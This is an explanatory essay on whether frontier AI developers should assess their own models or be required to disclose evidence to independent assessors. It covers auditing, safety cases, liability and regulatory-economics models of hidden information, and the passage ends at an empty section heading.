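# Information asymmetry: should AI developers who know more assess themselves or be made to disclose?

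## What developers know and the two conclusions drawn from it

Information asymmetry means that one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not. The seller of a used car, for example, may know about a gearbox fault that the buyer will only discover later. In artificial intelligence, the company that builds a model knows more about it than everyone else, including people who never use it but would suffer if it helped someone do serious harm. Some conclude that the companies should judge the safety of their own models because they know the most. Others conclude that the law should make the companies disclose what they know so that someone independent can judge the models' safety.

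The companies in question are frontier AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, and a company as a developer if it trains such models from scratch or significantly extends what they can do. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the best known. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, their safety assessments typically test whether a model can help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate sophisticated cyberattacks, or carry out AI research on its own. If a model crosses one of the company's danger thresholds, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable (Frontier Model Forum, *Third-Party Assessments*, 2025).

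Under self-certification, the developer judges whether its own product meets a standard, and that judgement is accepted. A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to give specified information to a regulator, an independent assessor or the public. An independent assessor is a person or body that judges the product without answering to the developer or gaining from a favourable verdict.

That last definition is stricter than everyday usage, because much of what is called third-party assessment is only partly independent. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out that outside testing organisations may depend on continued demand from the companies they test, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues add that developers usually grant access to non-public information through bespoke contracts, and can influence the scope,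 timing and publication of assessments.

### Facts, skill and the means to run tests

Suppose a developer has measured how much its new model helps people with no training in biology plan how to make a dangerous pathogen. It gave one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, and asked experts to score the written plans. The group with the model scored 1.6 times as high. The company's own policy sets the danger threshold at 2, so the company concluded that the model was below it. In an earlier trial that used a different way of prompting the model, the ratio was 2.3. The company's scientists believe a scoring error explains that number.

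The figures are invented, but the Forum itself mentions results close to a threshold, models that react surprisingly strongly to small changes of prompt, and scoring methods with unnoticed biases.

Part of the developer's advantage here is having facts that outsiders lack. Only the company has both ratios, the novices' conversations with the model, the score sheets and the details of how it trained the model. Outsiders have what the company publishes, and Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad finding. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. The reports were among the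 most detailed of their time, but each contained useful details that the other two lacked, so each company had left out something that a competitor published.

The gap between what developers and regulators know is widest for models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot find out for themselves that such a model exists, let alone what it can do. If a model is on the market, they can at least buy a subscription and test it.

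Interpreting the figures takes skill as well as access to them. Somebody who built the test and has worked with the model for months will have a useful opinion on whether the 2.3 was really an error. Thurnherr and colleagues note that interpreting a result accurately can require extensive knowledge of how the test came about. Industry relies most on this advantage of skill. The Forum credits internal teams with "deep knowledge of their systems and development processes".

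Developers' knowledge has gaps, though. Judging whether a novice's plan would work in a laboratory takes a microbiologist, and some of the relevant facts may be classified. The Forum concedes that model providers may lack the necessary data or expertise in such areas. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, goes further and argues that developers alone cannot fully understand the technology, especially its risks and harms. So on some questions the asymmetry is reversed, and the company needs information from outsiders.

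Developers are also better placed to run tests. To settle whether the 2.3 was a fluke, someone has to repeat the trial with the right version of the model, perhaps with its safeguards switched off, and pay for it. The developer can start right away, but an outsider needs permission. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) brings together research on how permission works in practice. Developers decide who gets access and in what form. Many rigorous audits require more than sending a model questions and reading the answers, and researchers who probe a model risk losing their access or facing legal threats. Bommasani and colleagues recount that in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour to protect independent evaluation from such retaliation.

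Some parts of developers' advantage are easier to share than others. A company can send score sheets in an afternoon. It can also let outsiders test a model through a special research interface or on its own premises, so whether they can run tests depends largely on permission and money. Skill is harder to transfer, since much of it is held by people who have worked with a model for a long time. Anyone who bases an argument on developers knowing more should specify whether they mean test results, access or skill.

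### Two arguments from the same premise

The case for self-certification, stated as plainly as possible, goes like this:

1. The developer knows more about its model than anyone else does.
2. Whoever knows most about a model will give the best judgement of its safety.
3. The judgement that counts should be the best one available.
4. Therefore the developer's judgement of its own model should count.

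And the case for disclosure:

1. The developer knows more about its model than anyone else does.
2. Nobody else can judge the model's safety well without that knowledge.
3. People who bear a risk should have a judgement of it from someone who does not profit from the answer.
4. Therefore the law should require the developer to give its knowledge to an independent assessor.

The arguments for self-assessment and for mandatory disclosure both start from the premise that AI developers know more about their systems than outsiders do. This premise doesn't imply either conclusion, because it doesn't establish what developers want or whether their information can be transferred to others.

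If the argument for self-certification fails, it is because it assumes that whoever knows most will judge best. A company can reach a sound opinion and still not report it faithfully. If the 2.3 was an error, the imagined company can launch on schedule, but if it was real, the company faces months of extra work on safeguards while its rivals sell. The company's scientists know better than anyone which explanation is right, so nobody can contradict them if they settle on the convenient one. Economists use the term bias for the gap between the decision the firm prefers and the one the public would prefer on the same facts. If the gap is small, self-certification makes sense, and it hardly matters whether the firm's knowledge could be transferred to others, because the firm would use it as the public wishes.

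People disagree about how large the information gap is for AI developers. Brundage and colleagues grant that many developers invest substantially in safety, but see a structural conflict of interest because the company deciding when its system is too risky to release is also pursuing capability, speed and market position. They mention internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

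Bommasani and colleagues draw lessons from older industries. In 1954 American tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, while privately funding research that reinforced the link between smoking and disease. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled the course of global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 per cent, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues are careful not to attribute the motives of tobacco and oil companies to AI companies. They are right to be, because they chose the cases for their lessons, and a handful of scandals cannot show how often informed firms mislead. The cases do show that knowing more does not guarantee that a firm will give an honest verdict. Liability eventually aligned the tobacco companies' interests with the public's, but this took more than four decades. Their 1998 settlement cost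 them an estimated $200 to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

Another possible argument for self-certification, which can hold even where interests differ somewhat, is that the knowledge cannot be transferred. The company's scientists may be sure that the 2.3 was an error for reasons that come from long experience and that no file would convey. An outside judge would then be impartial but ignorant, and whether that is better than an informed but partial judge depends on the degree of ignorance and bias. Economists have worked out conditions under which it is better to delegate, which means leaving the decision to the better informed party, with or without limits on what it may choose. The argument carries real weight for skill, but very little for test results and logs.

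The argument for disclosure also skips some steps. It works only if the company can share the information. In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), vendors who fill in fact sheets on their AI products for public agencies describe two obstacles. They worry that competitors will get hold of their written answers, and they often don't know the answers because they have built on other firms' systems and no one in the supply chain sees the whole product. A frontier developer is at the top of that chain, so it should know more of the answers, except on how customers use its model.

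The recipient must also be able to check the information it receives, and some statements are easier to check than others. An assessor who has the novices' plans can score them again. The statement "these are all the trials we ran" is much harder to test, and it is the one that matters for the missing 2.3. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty with training data in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*: there are methods for testing whether a developer used a particular document, but it is very difficult for someone who doesn't know what to look for to verify that a list of sources is complete.

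Finally, whoever receives the information must be able to use it. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) say that a government recipient needs enough security to protect sensitive material, the technical competence to draw conclusions from it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. They call this combination a new "muscle" that governments have yet to develop.

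The dispute therefore depends on questions that evidence can at least partly settle: how far developers' interests diverge from the public's, how much of what they know can be shared outside the company, whether the recipient can tell a complete account from an edited one, and whether it has the staff and authority to act on what it finds. The answers need not be the same for every part of an assessment. Thurnherr and colleagues separate developing a test, conducting it and interpreting it, though they warn that the boundaries blur. They think having AI companies develop tests can be valuable and cheap when the work takes a lot of expertise and model access, provided the conflict of interest is kept in check. So a company might sensibly design the pathogen trial while someone else announces the results.

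### The verdict and the evidence behind it

A developer can disclose only its conclusion about safety, or it can disclose the underlying evidence by giving others the data, logs and model access they need to reach their own conclusion. Some arrangements mix the two. A disclosure law that obtains only conclusions is closer to self-certification than its name suggests, since the company still does all the judging and only has to publish its conclusion.

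| What the developer provides | What an outsider can do with it in the pathogen example |
|---|---|
| The verdict: "below our threshold" | Believe it or not |
| A summary of results | See that 1.6 is not far from 2 |
| A written argument from results to conclusion | Look for weak steps and unstated assumptions |
| The test design, plans and score sheets | Ask whether the test measures real danger; score the plans again |
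| Access to the model | Repeat the trial and obtain a separate ratio |
| Continuing access to staff and internal records | Come across the 2.3 without a hint from the company |

The written argument in the third row is usually called a safety case. Safety-critical industries have relied on safety cases for decades, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes them as structured frameworks for thinking about a system's safety, which should result in a compelling and defensible argument. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, however, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that a team told to write a case for safety will look for reasons why the model is safe, under pressure to make the company look good. He would rather AI companies write a risk report, which gathers the significant evidence on both sides and need not state how large the risk is. Outsiders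 without a conflict of interest would review the report, including anything the company had redacted.

Greenblatt takes one objection to this seriously. Companies can hide bad evidence or avoid looking for it, so a report that finds no compelling evidence of risk will sound like permission to proceed, whereas "the company cannot show that this is safe" sounds like a reason to stop. He answers that in practice companies would write poor safety cases and face no consequences. Requiring companies to show that their systems are safe is very valuable if a regulator has the power to refuse, but otherwise it is probably better to have the evidence.

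Entries further down the table rely less on the developer's own account. The Forum distinguishes a review of methods from a replication of results. Reviewers of the method can ask whether a test of pathogen knowledge measures the ability to build a weapon or only general microbiology, but they cannot catch a mistake in how the company carried out the test. Only replication or a fresh scoring would help with the disputed 2.3. Replication may require a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts, which the Forum admits is often difficult to achieve.

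Brundage and colleagues turn the same idea into four assurance levels. An auditor relies heavily on information from the company at the lower levels and can rule out significant deception at the highest. They placed the best practice of January 2026 at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes an arrangement that fits the last row of the table. Assessors would have the same access as staff who do comparable work, and would publish at least quarterly, with control over their own text and only narrow redactions.

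The public can also receive a verdict without seeing the evidence behind it. A financial auditor reads a company's confidential books and publishes an opinion, and Brundage and colleagues want something similar for AI, partly because they accept that many details should stay confidential. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends making "insufficient evidence" a valid finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding evidence. An assessor who had heard of the 2.3 but never seen the score sheets could then report exactly that.

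### Who holds which view

Hardly anyone defends pure self-certification in public. The industry bodies come closest. The Forum's position is that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal processes, and that the developer decides when to bring assessors in and how deep they go. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly presents outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), citing CNN, reported that by September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a joint standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. The individual firm would then no longer judge its own models, but how independent the judgment was from the industry would depend on who ran the body.

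The most influential middle position is "trust but verify", which Bommasani and colleagues set out in June 2025. It recognises "the distinctive insights and expertise of foundation model developers" while ensuring that others can validate their claims. They argue that transparency is necessary but insufficient, because developers can disclose only what they know. Outside evaluators are far more numerous, have more varied backgrounds, and have no commercial ties to the developer.

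In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published guidance on putting the idea into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) treats California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as an example of the idea. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and it gives government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims.

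"Trust but verify" depends on how strong the verification is. Strong verification reduces the trust to little more than letting the company report first, whereas under weak verification the company certifies itself and files paperwork. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) puts the California law nearer the weak end, arguing that it contains no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the law a first step and say that California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

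Proponents of reporting duties start from the same asymmetry and emphasize disclosure. Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proposed in 2024 that developers report to different recipients according to how sensitive the information is. Details of training runs would go only to governments. Risk assessments, incidents and safeguards would go to governments, independent experts, and other developers on condition that they report too. In the example, all of these recipients would receive the ratios, but only the government would learn how the company built the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) extends reporting to models that never leave the company, and specifies what firms should report about these models' capabilities, use, safeguards and governance.

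Sceptics doubt that disclosure achieves much. Shen and colleagues identify three gaps in rules on training data, all of which could occur in the pathogen case. Lawmakers may require something that does not serve their purpose, so that a summary with the 1.6 in it satisfies the law. Nobody may check whether the summary is accurate. And even an accurate summary may not change what the company does. Shen and colleagues draw on earlier work, including Ben-Shahar and Schneider's point that most people find mandated disclosures neither comprehensible nor useful, and a study by Fung and others of 18 transparency policies, which found that public disclosures frequently fail. The venture capital firm a16z, which has an interest in the matter, raises a different objection. Its *AI Model Facts* argues that mandates can burden small developers most.

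None of this justifies letting developers certify themselves. Most of the older evidence concerns notices to the general public, and a microbiologist with the score sheets and access to the model is in a very different position from a shopper reading a label. The doubts about checking apply to both, and they are stronger if the agency that receives the score sheets has no microbiologist.

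## What regulatory economics says about a firm with hidden information

Economists have long asked how much a regulator should give up to learn what a firm knows. The usual example is a monopoly such as an electricity company, which knows its costs better than the regulator that controls its prices. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, describes the early literature as resting on rather arbitrary assumptions, such as that a monopolist must earn more than the market rate of return. It credits David Sappington, and Baron and Myerson in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982), with changing this. They treated regulation as a game against a firm with private information and worked out the best the regulator can do. Researchers now apply the same method to AI. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), the regulator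 designs the rules and the companies that provide models may misreport what they know.

### A regulator that cannot see costs

Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, give a simple version of Baron and Myerson's model in which the firm's cost per unit is either low or high. The firm knows which. The regulator knows the two possible values and how likely each is, but never observes the actual cost. Events then run as follows:

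1. The regulator announces two offers, one for a firm that reports a low cost and one for a firm that reports a high cost. Each offer consists of a price to charge customers and a subsidy.
2. The firm reports a cost, or refuses both offers and closes.
3. The firm charges the price that goes with its report, serves everyone who wants to buy at that price, and collects the subsidy.

If the regulator could see the cost, it would set the price equal to the cost per unit and pay a subsidy that just covered the firm's fixed costs. The firm would break even. But if the regulator makes the same offers without seeing the cost, a low-cost firm will report a high cost, charge the higher price and keep the difference on every unit it sells. To make honesty worthwhile, the regulator has to let the low-cost firm earn at least as much as it could by lying:

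profit of a low-cost firm ≥ (high cost − low cost) × quantity sold at the high-cost price

This profit is the information rent, which a firm earns because the regulator cannot see what the firm knows. A high-cost firm earns no rent, since it would lose money by claiming its costs were low.

No cleverer scheme can avoid the rent. By a theorem called the revelation principle, anything a regulator can achieve with complicated rules, it can also achieve by asking the firm for its cost and making it in the firm's interest to answer truthfully. The inequality applies to every scheme of that kind.

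The regulator can shrink the rent, though, because the rent depends on how much a high-cost firm sells. If the regulator raises the price that goes with a high report, customers buy less and there are fewer units on which a liar could profit. The drawback is that when the firm's cost really is high, some customers go without something they value at more than it costs to make. Baron and Myerson's solution balances the two:

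price after a high report = high cost + φ/(1 − φ) × (1 − α) × (high cost − low cost)

Here φ is the probability that the firm's cost is low, and α, between 0 and 1, is the value the regulator puts on a dollar of the firm's profit compared with a dollar for customers. The regulator distorts the price more if it cares little about profits, or if a low cost is likely, because it would then often have to pay the rent. After a low report the price stays equal to cost, since no firm gains by falsely reporting a low cost.

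If α is 1, the distortion disappears because the regulator treats the rent as a transfer from customers to shareholders, with no net loss. Armstrong and Sappington note that a regulator might care less about profits because shareholders may be richer than customers or may live elsewhere. Another approach treats the two groups equally but counts the harm done by the taxes that pay for subsidies, which by one estimate they cite is about 30 cents per dollar raised in developed countries. Its conclusions are similar.

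### What a look at the books is worth

Suppose that a regulator wants an AI developer to add a filter that blocks requests for help with making pathogens. The filter is worth $36 million to the public. It costs the developer either $10 million or $20 million, with equal chances, and only the developer knows which. The regulator pays for the filter and cares only about the public's gain. In millions of dollars, its options are:

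| What the regulator does | Public gain if the cost is 10 | Public gain if the cost is 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the cost and pays exactly that | 26 | 16 | 21 |
| Pays 20 whatever the developer says | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Offers 10, take it or leave it | 26 | 0, because the developer refuses | 13 |

A regulator that cannot see the developer's cost should pay 20. A low-cost developer then earns a rent of 10, and because the cost is low half the time, the average rent is 5. Knowing the cost would raise the regulator's expected net benefit by the same amount, from 16 to 21, so the regulator would pay up to 5 to see the developer's books before making an offer.

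The public gets its filter in either case, and the only harm is that it pays too much. But if the filter is worth only 28, paying 20 leaves the public with 8, while offering 10 leaves it with 18 half the time, or 9 on average. The regulator should therefore offer 10, even though half the time the public will go without a filter that was worth 28 and would have cost 20. The lower offer becomes the better choice when the filter's value falls below 30, which is also the figure the formula gives for a regulator that puts no weight on profit (20 + 1 × 1 × 10). Armstrong and Sappington note that economists often call this inflated figure the firm's "virtual cost". A regulator that doesn't know the cost therefore overpays for very valuable safeguards and does without some moderately valuable ones.

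### What an audit adds

*Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) models a regulator that can pay for an audit to reveal a firm's actual cost. Under the best policy, the regulator audits when the firm reports a high cost and orders a refund if the actual cost is lower than the report implied. The regulator doesn't need to audit low reports because a firm gains nothing by understating its cost.

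In the filter example, a developer that falsely claimed a cost of 20 would have to return 10, so it might as well tell the truth. The regulator would then audit only half the time. Since the information is worth 5 on average, each audit is worth up to 10.

Under this policy, every developer the regulator audits has told the truth. The regulator will therefore be tempted to skip audits to save the auditor's fee, and once developers expect that, they gain from lying again. Armstrong and Sappington stress that the result assumes the regulator can commit to auditing.

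Real audits also make mistakes, but they can still deter lying if the payments can vary enough. Suppose an audit is right three times out of four. The regulator could pay a developer that reports a cost of 20 either 25 if the audit agrees or 5 if it doesn't. An honest high-cost developer would receive 20 on average, while a low-cost developer that lied would receive 10 on average and gain nothing. If the audit were right only 60 per cent of the time, the regulator would have to pay 40 when the audit agreed and fine the developer 10 when it didn't. The less accurate the audit, the more an honest firm can lose through bad luck. If the firm cannot bear such losses, or the law limits penalties, the regulator must again leave it some of the rent.

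The auditor may have interests too. If an auditor discovers that the cost is 10, the developer would pay up to 10 to keep that quiet. Armstrong and Sappington mention that a firm can offer a regulator lucrative employment instead of an outright bribe. In their analysis, the government counters this by rewarding the regulator for revealing such facts, and by distorting prices further so that the firm gains less from the regulator's silence. Testing organisations that rely on repeat business have a similar incentive to keep quiet, even if nobody offers them anything.

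### Giving the firm the whole surplus

The first solution Baron and Myerson discuss, from Loeb and Magat's *Decentralized method for utility regulation* (1979), needs no reports or audits. The regulator lets the utility set its own price and pays it a subsidy equal to the consumer surplus, the difference between what customers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. The firm's income then equals the whole benefit it creates, so its most profitable price is also the best price for society. The firm will find that price by using knowledge that the regulator never sees.

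Under this approach, the regulator would pay the developer 36 for the filter, which is its full value. The developer would build it if it cost 10 or 20 and refuse if it cost 40. This decision is always correct, but the public gains nothing after paying that price.

Loeb and Magat propose recovering the money with a lump-sum tax or by auctioning the right to run the utility. How much the public recovers depends on when the firm learns its cost. If several firms bid before any of them knows its cost, competition could push the price of that right up to 21, and the public would do as well as if it had known the cost itself. If a single firm already knows its cost, the regulator can charge no more than 16 without driving away a high-cost firm. Paying 36 and charging 16 is a net payment of 20, so the public is no better off than before.

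Self-regulation is optimal when the firm receives every social gain and bears every social loss from its decision, because the firm then has no bias and its extra knowledge can only help. This assumes that the public can recover the firm's gains in advance or doesn't mind who keeps them.

No AI developer is in that position. Much of a model's benefit goes to its users and the people they serve, and some of its harm falls on strangers. Nobody seriously proposes to pay developers the full social value of their models, but the law can already make firms bear losses through liability.

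### Whether liability could do this for AI

To see how liability would work, suppose everyone knows the filter costs 20, and the hidden fact is whether the model is dangerous. The filter prevents harm of 36 if the model is dangerous and none if it isn't, and the two cases are equally likely. Ordering the filter for every model would cost 20 per model and prevent harm of 18 on average, so a regulator would do better to order none. Someone who knew which models were dangerous could use the filter only on those, gaining 16 half the time, or 8 on average.

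Developers will install the filter only on dangerous models if courts make them pay in full for harm. The public then gets the 8 without anyone having to disclose anything. But this only works if the developer expects to pay at least 20 of the 36. A developer with assets of 15 will never install the filter, and neither will one with ample assets but only an even chance of being sued, because it expects to pay 18.

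Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, analyses both problems in general form. A firm spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. Society wants to minimise x + p(x) × h. A firm that has assets y and faces a lawsuit with probability q minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is whichever is smaller, the harm or the firm's assets. The firm takes the care that would be right if the harm were only q × min(h, y). For example, if an accident could do $200 billion of damage and the firm has $20 billion and an even chance of escaping suit, it will be as careful as if the damage were $10 billion. Doubling the damage to $400 billion would make no difference to its behaviour.

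Shavell's regulator cannot observe each firm's h, so it sets a single standard that suits the average firm but is too strict for safer firms and too lax for more dangerous ones. If firms would always pay in full for the harm they cause, liability alone is best. If they would pay somewhat less, combining liability with a standard is best, and the standard can be lower than it would be without liability because the more dangerous firms will choose to exceed it. If they would pay very little, liability adds nothing to the standard.

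*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment usually call for direct regulation. Shavell (2005) adds that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they could do will take up risky activities too often, and examines minimum asset and insurance requirements as remedies. For AI, this problem would mean developers releasing models that are not worth releasing however much care the developer takes.

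To judge whether AI developers could pay damages, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses a test figure of about $20 billion, because insurers could feasibly cover all or most of that amount. Some companies could pay far more, especially if they could spread the payments over decades, as the tobacco manufacturers did. But an essay in Noema imagines an AI system that kills a million people and points out that any compensation on that scale would bankrupt the company and exhaust its insurance, leaving it with no financial reason to avoid further harm. The essay suggests punitive damages.

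Chen et al. model liability for AI-powered products and find some support for charging firms more than the harm they do in ordinary accidents, since this can discourage giving AI too much autonomy. They also find that liability cannot be fully efficient when research aims to reduce extreme risks, and that regulation can do better there. Liability looks well suited to faulty code or bad financial advice, where a developer can afford the damages and the victim knows whom to sue, but neither condition holds in the pathogen case.

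Shavell writes that firms may avoid being sued because the harm is hard to trace to its source or is spread over many people. Both could apply to a pathogen made with a chatbot's help. The harm could be especially hard to trace if the pathogen's maker had consulted several chatbots and a library.

Some proposals would deliberately reduce liability. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that government-authorised private bodies certify developers who opt in, who would then be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their models. For that kind of harm, q falls towards zero, and the certifier's standard has to replace the incentive that liability gave. This exchange may be worthwhile if the certifier is competent and independent. But it would be a poor argument for letting developers assess themselves, because it removes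 one of the few things that would make their assessments reliable.

### Where the analogy breaks down

In Baron and Myerson's model, the firm hides its cost by exaggerating it, but the regulator can at least see whether the firm delivered what it promised. An AI developer may instead be hiding danger by understating it, and others may discover the danger only when it causes an accident.

The results depend heavily on what is hidden. Armstrong and Sappington, in *Toward a Synthesis of Models of Regulatory Policy Design with Limited Information*, compare a firm that hides its costs with one that hides how much customers want its product. If extra units don't get cheaper to make, a regulator facing hidden demand can do as well as if it knew everything, and the firm earns no rent. If extra units do get cheaper, the regulator may do best to ignore the firm's knowledge and set a single price. So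 the public does not always have to pay a developer a rent for the truth about danger. In the version of the filter example with a known cost, the regulator could reimburse the 20, and the developer would then have no reason to lie unless installing the filter also delayed its launch.

The economic model relies on payments, but AI regulators do not normally reimburse developers for safeguards. Without reimbursement, admitting that an AI model is dangerous costs the developer 20 and calling it safe costs nothing, so developers will call every model safe unless something else deters them, such as a penalty for false reports. Economists have reworked the original economic model without subsidies. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) gives conditions under which a price cap is best, and *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy* (Wei and Zou,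 2026) gives conditions under which it is best to leave the firm unregulated.

Permission to sell is the closest thing an AI regulator has to a subsidy. A developer that expects large profits from a launch will accept expensive conditions in return for permission. But the regulator has no such leverage over models that a company keeps for its own use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* makes this point about AIREA, an American proposal whose ban on deployment can be enforced from outside only once a system leaves the developer's custody. The proposal's power to demand information has a similar flaw, because the regulator must already know whom to ask.

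Baron and Myerson's regulator knows much more than an AI regulator does. It knows that the firm exists, what its costs might be and how likely each possible cost is. Guo and Shmaya (2025) drop the assumption that the regulator knows these probabilities and look for a policy that works fairly well in all circumstances, which is closer to what an AI regulator needs.

The model also assumes that the firm knows its own type, the hidden fact about itself. AI developers often don't. The scientists in the imagined pathogen trial could not be sure that the 2.3 was an error. Liability does little about an honest mistake, because a developer convinced that its model is safe won't install the filter, however much it would owe after an accident. Shavell finds that firms that underestimate a risk the regulator understands better take even less care than their limited assets and chance of escaping a lawsuit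 would explain.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, build this uncertainty into a model of AI. They show that taxing developers for the harm they may cause does not produce the best outcome, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what each of them expects. They propose that the regulator first decide whether a system can be released immediately or must go through a limited trial, and then use the trial results to approve or withdraw it. Inspecting the developer's records would not be enough in such a case, because they don't yet show how harmful the system is and someone has to run the trial to find out.

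## When it is better to let the informed party decide

A regulator that can neither pay nor fine a developer must either ask the developer what it knows and then decide, or let the developer decide. Economists have compared these arrangements since the 1980s. Under fairly broad conditions, the public does better if the informed party decides, even though that party has its own interests. This result is the strongest formal argument for self-certification.

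### What a regulator can learn by asking

Suppose a regulator must decide how widely a developer may release a new model. The right answer is a number x, where 0 means that only the developer's own staff should use the model, and higher numbers mean wider access with fewer safeguards. The regulator knows only that x lies between 0 and 1, and considers every value equally likely. The developer knows x, but it profits from wide releases and would prefer x + b, where b is its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual decision and the one it prefers:

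public's loss = (decision − x)²

developer's loss = (decision − x − b)²

Anything the developer tells the regulator about x is cheap talk, meaning that the developer can say it without penalty and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such statements can convey. They cannot convey the exact truth. If the regulator believed every report and acted on it, a developer with a bias of 0.05 and a true x of 0.40 would report 0.45 and get what it wanted. The regulator would anticipate this and stop believing precise reports.

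Vaguer statements can still be credible. In Crawford and Sobel's solution, the developer reveals only which of several intervals contains x. With a bias of 0.05, there are three intervals: 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1. The regulator responds with the midpoint of the reported interval, which is 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. A developer whose x is on the first boundary wants a decision of about 0.18, which is equally far from 0.07 and 0.30, so the developer gains nothing by claiming to be in the higher interval. Developers with a lower x would do worse by claiming this.

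Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b, where b is the developer's bias. The developer's statements are therefore vaguest when it reports that its model is safe, because that is what it wants the regulator to believe. The number of intervals, N, is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. N falls as the bias grows, and when b is 1/4 or more there is only one interval, so the developer's statements convey no information.

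Even this assumes that the expert and the listener communicate as well as they can. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) warns that they may instead settle into a pattern in which the expert's advice is worthless and the listener ignores it, a risk that delegating the decision to the expert avoids.

### Comparing the costs

If the regulator lets the developer decide, the developer chooses x + b. The decision is then wrong by b every time, and the public's loss is b². If the regulator asks and then decides, the public's average loss is

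1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is what the public would lose if the N intervals were equally long. The second is the extra loss caused by their unequal lengths.

| Bias b | Intervals N | Loss if the regulator asks, then decides | Loss if the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.09 |

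Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, which the UK's financial regulator funded, analyses the same case for financial advisers. Delegation is better whenever talk conveys any information, and it remains better even after talk becomes useless, until the bias reaches about 0.29. Beyond that point the regulator should ignore the developer and choose 0.5, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

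The figure of 0.29 is also the standard deviation of x, a common measure of how uncertain the regulator is. The comparison thus depends on the developer's bias relative to the regulator's uncertainty. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, proves more generally that a principal should delegate to a better informed agent, not just consult it, as long as their conflict is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

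When the developer's bias, b, is small, the regulator loses less by delegating the decision than by relying on the developer's reports. The loss from delegation is b², while the loss from communication is roughly b/3, so halving the bias cuts the first to a quarter but the second only to half. The developer keeps its reports vague because a regulator that knew the exact truth would act on it without regard to the developer's wishes. If the regulator gives up the power to decide, the decision uses everything the developer knows.

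A neutral mediator hardly changes the comparison if it cannot check what the expert says. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) cites a result by Goltsman and others for a mediator who hears the expert's report and recommends a decision. The best possible mediator reduces the loss to b(1 − b)/3, where b is the expert's bias. With a bias of 0.2, the loss is 0.053, which is still worse than the 0.04 from delegation. Mediation does better than delegation only when the bias exceeds 1/4. An outside body that only reads a developer's statements and passes on advice is in much the same position as this mediator.

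Some changes to the assumptions favour asking the informed party over letting it decide. In *Lecture 4*, an MIT lecture on cheap talk, Wolitzky (2024) describes a decision-maker who hears from two informed parties and can threaten to make a decision both would hate if their reports disagree. Both then tell the truth. Wolitzky calls the assumption that such a decision exists illustrative and not necessarily realistic. The threat would also fail if the two parties could agree on a story beforehand, as colleagues at one company could.

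Credulous listeners change the result too. Ottaviani considers an adviser with a mixed audience, like the audience for published safety claims, in which some people discount what they hear and others take it literally. The adviser then exaggerates by b/(1 − p), where p is the share of sophisticated listeners. If half the audience is credulous and the bias b is 0.05, a developer will overstate x by 0.1. Sophisticated readers subtract 0.1 and learn x exactly, while credulous readers lose 0.01, four times what they would lose if the developer decided for them.

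### If someone can check

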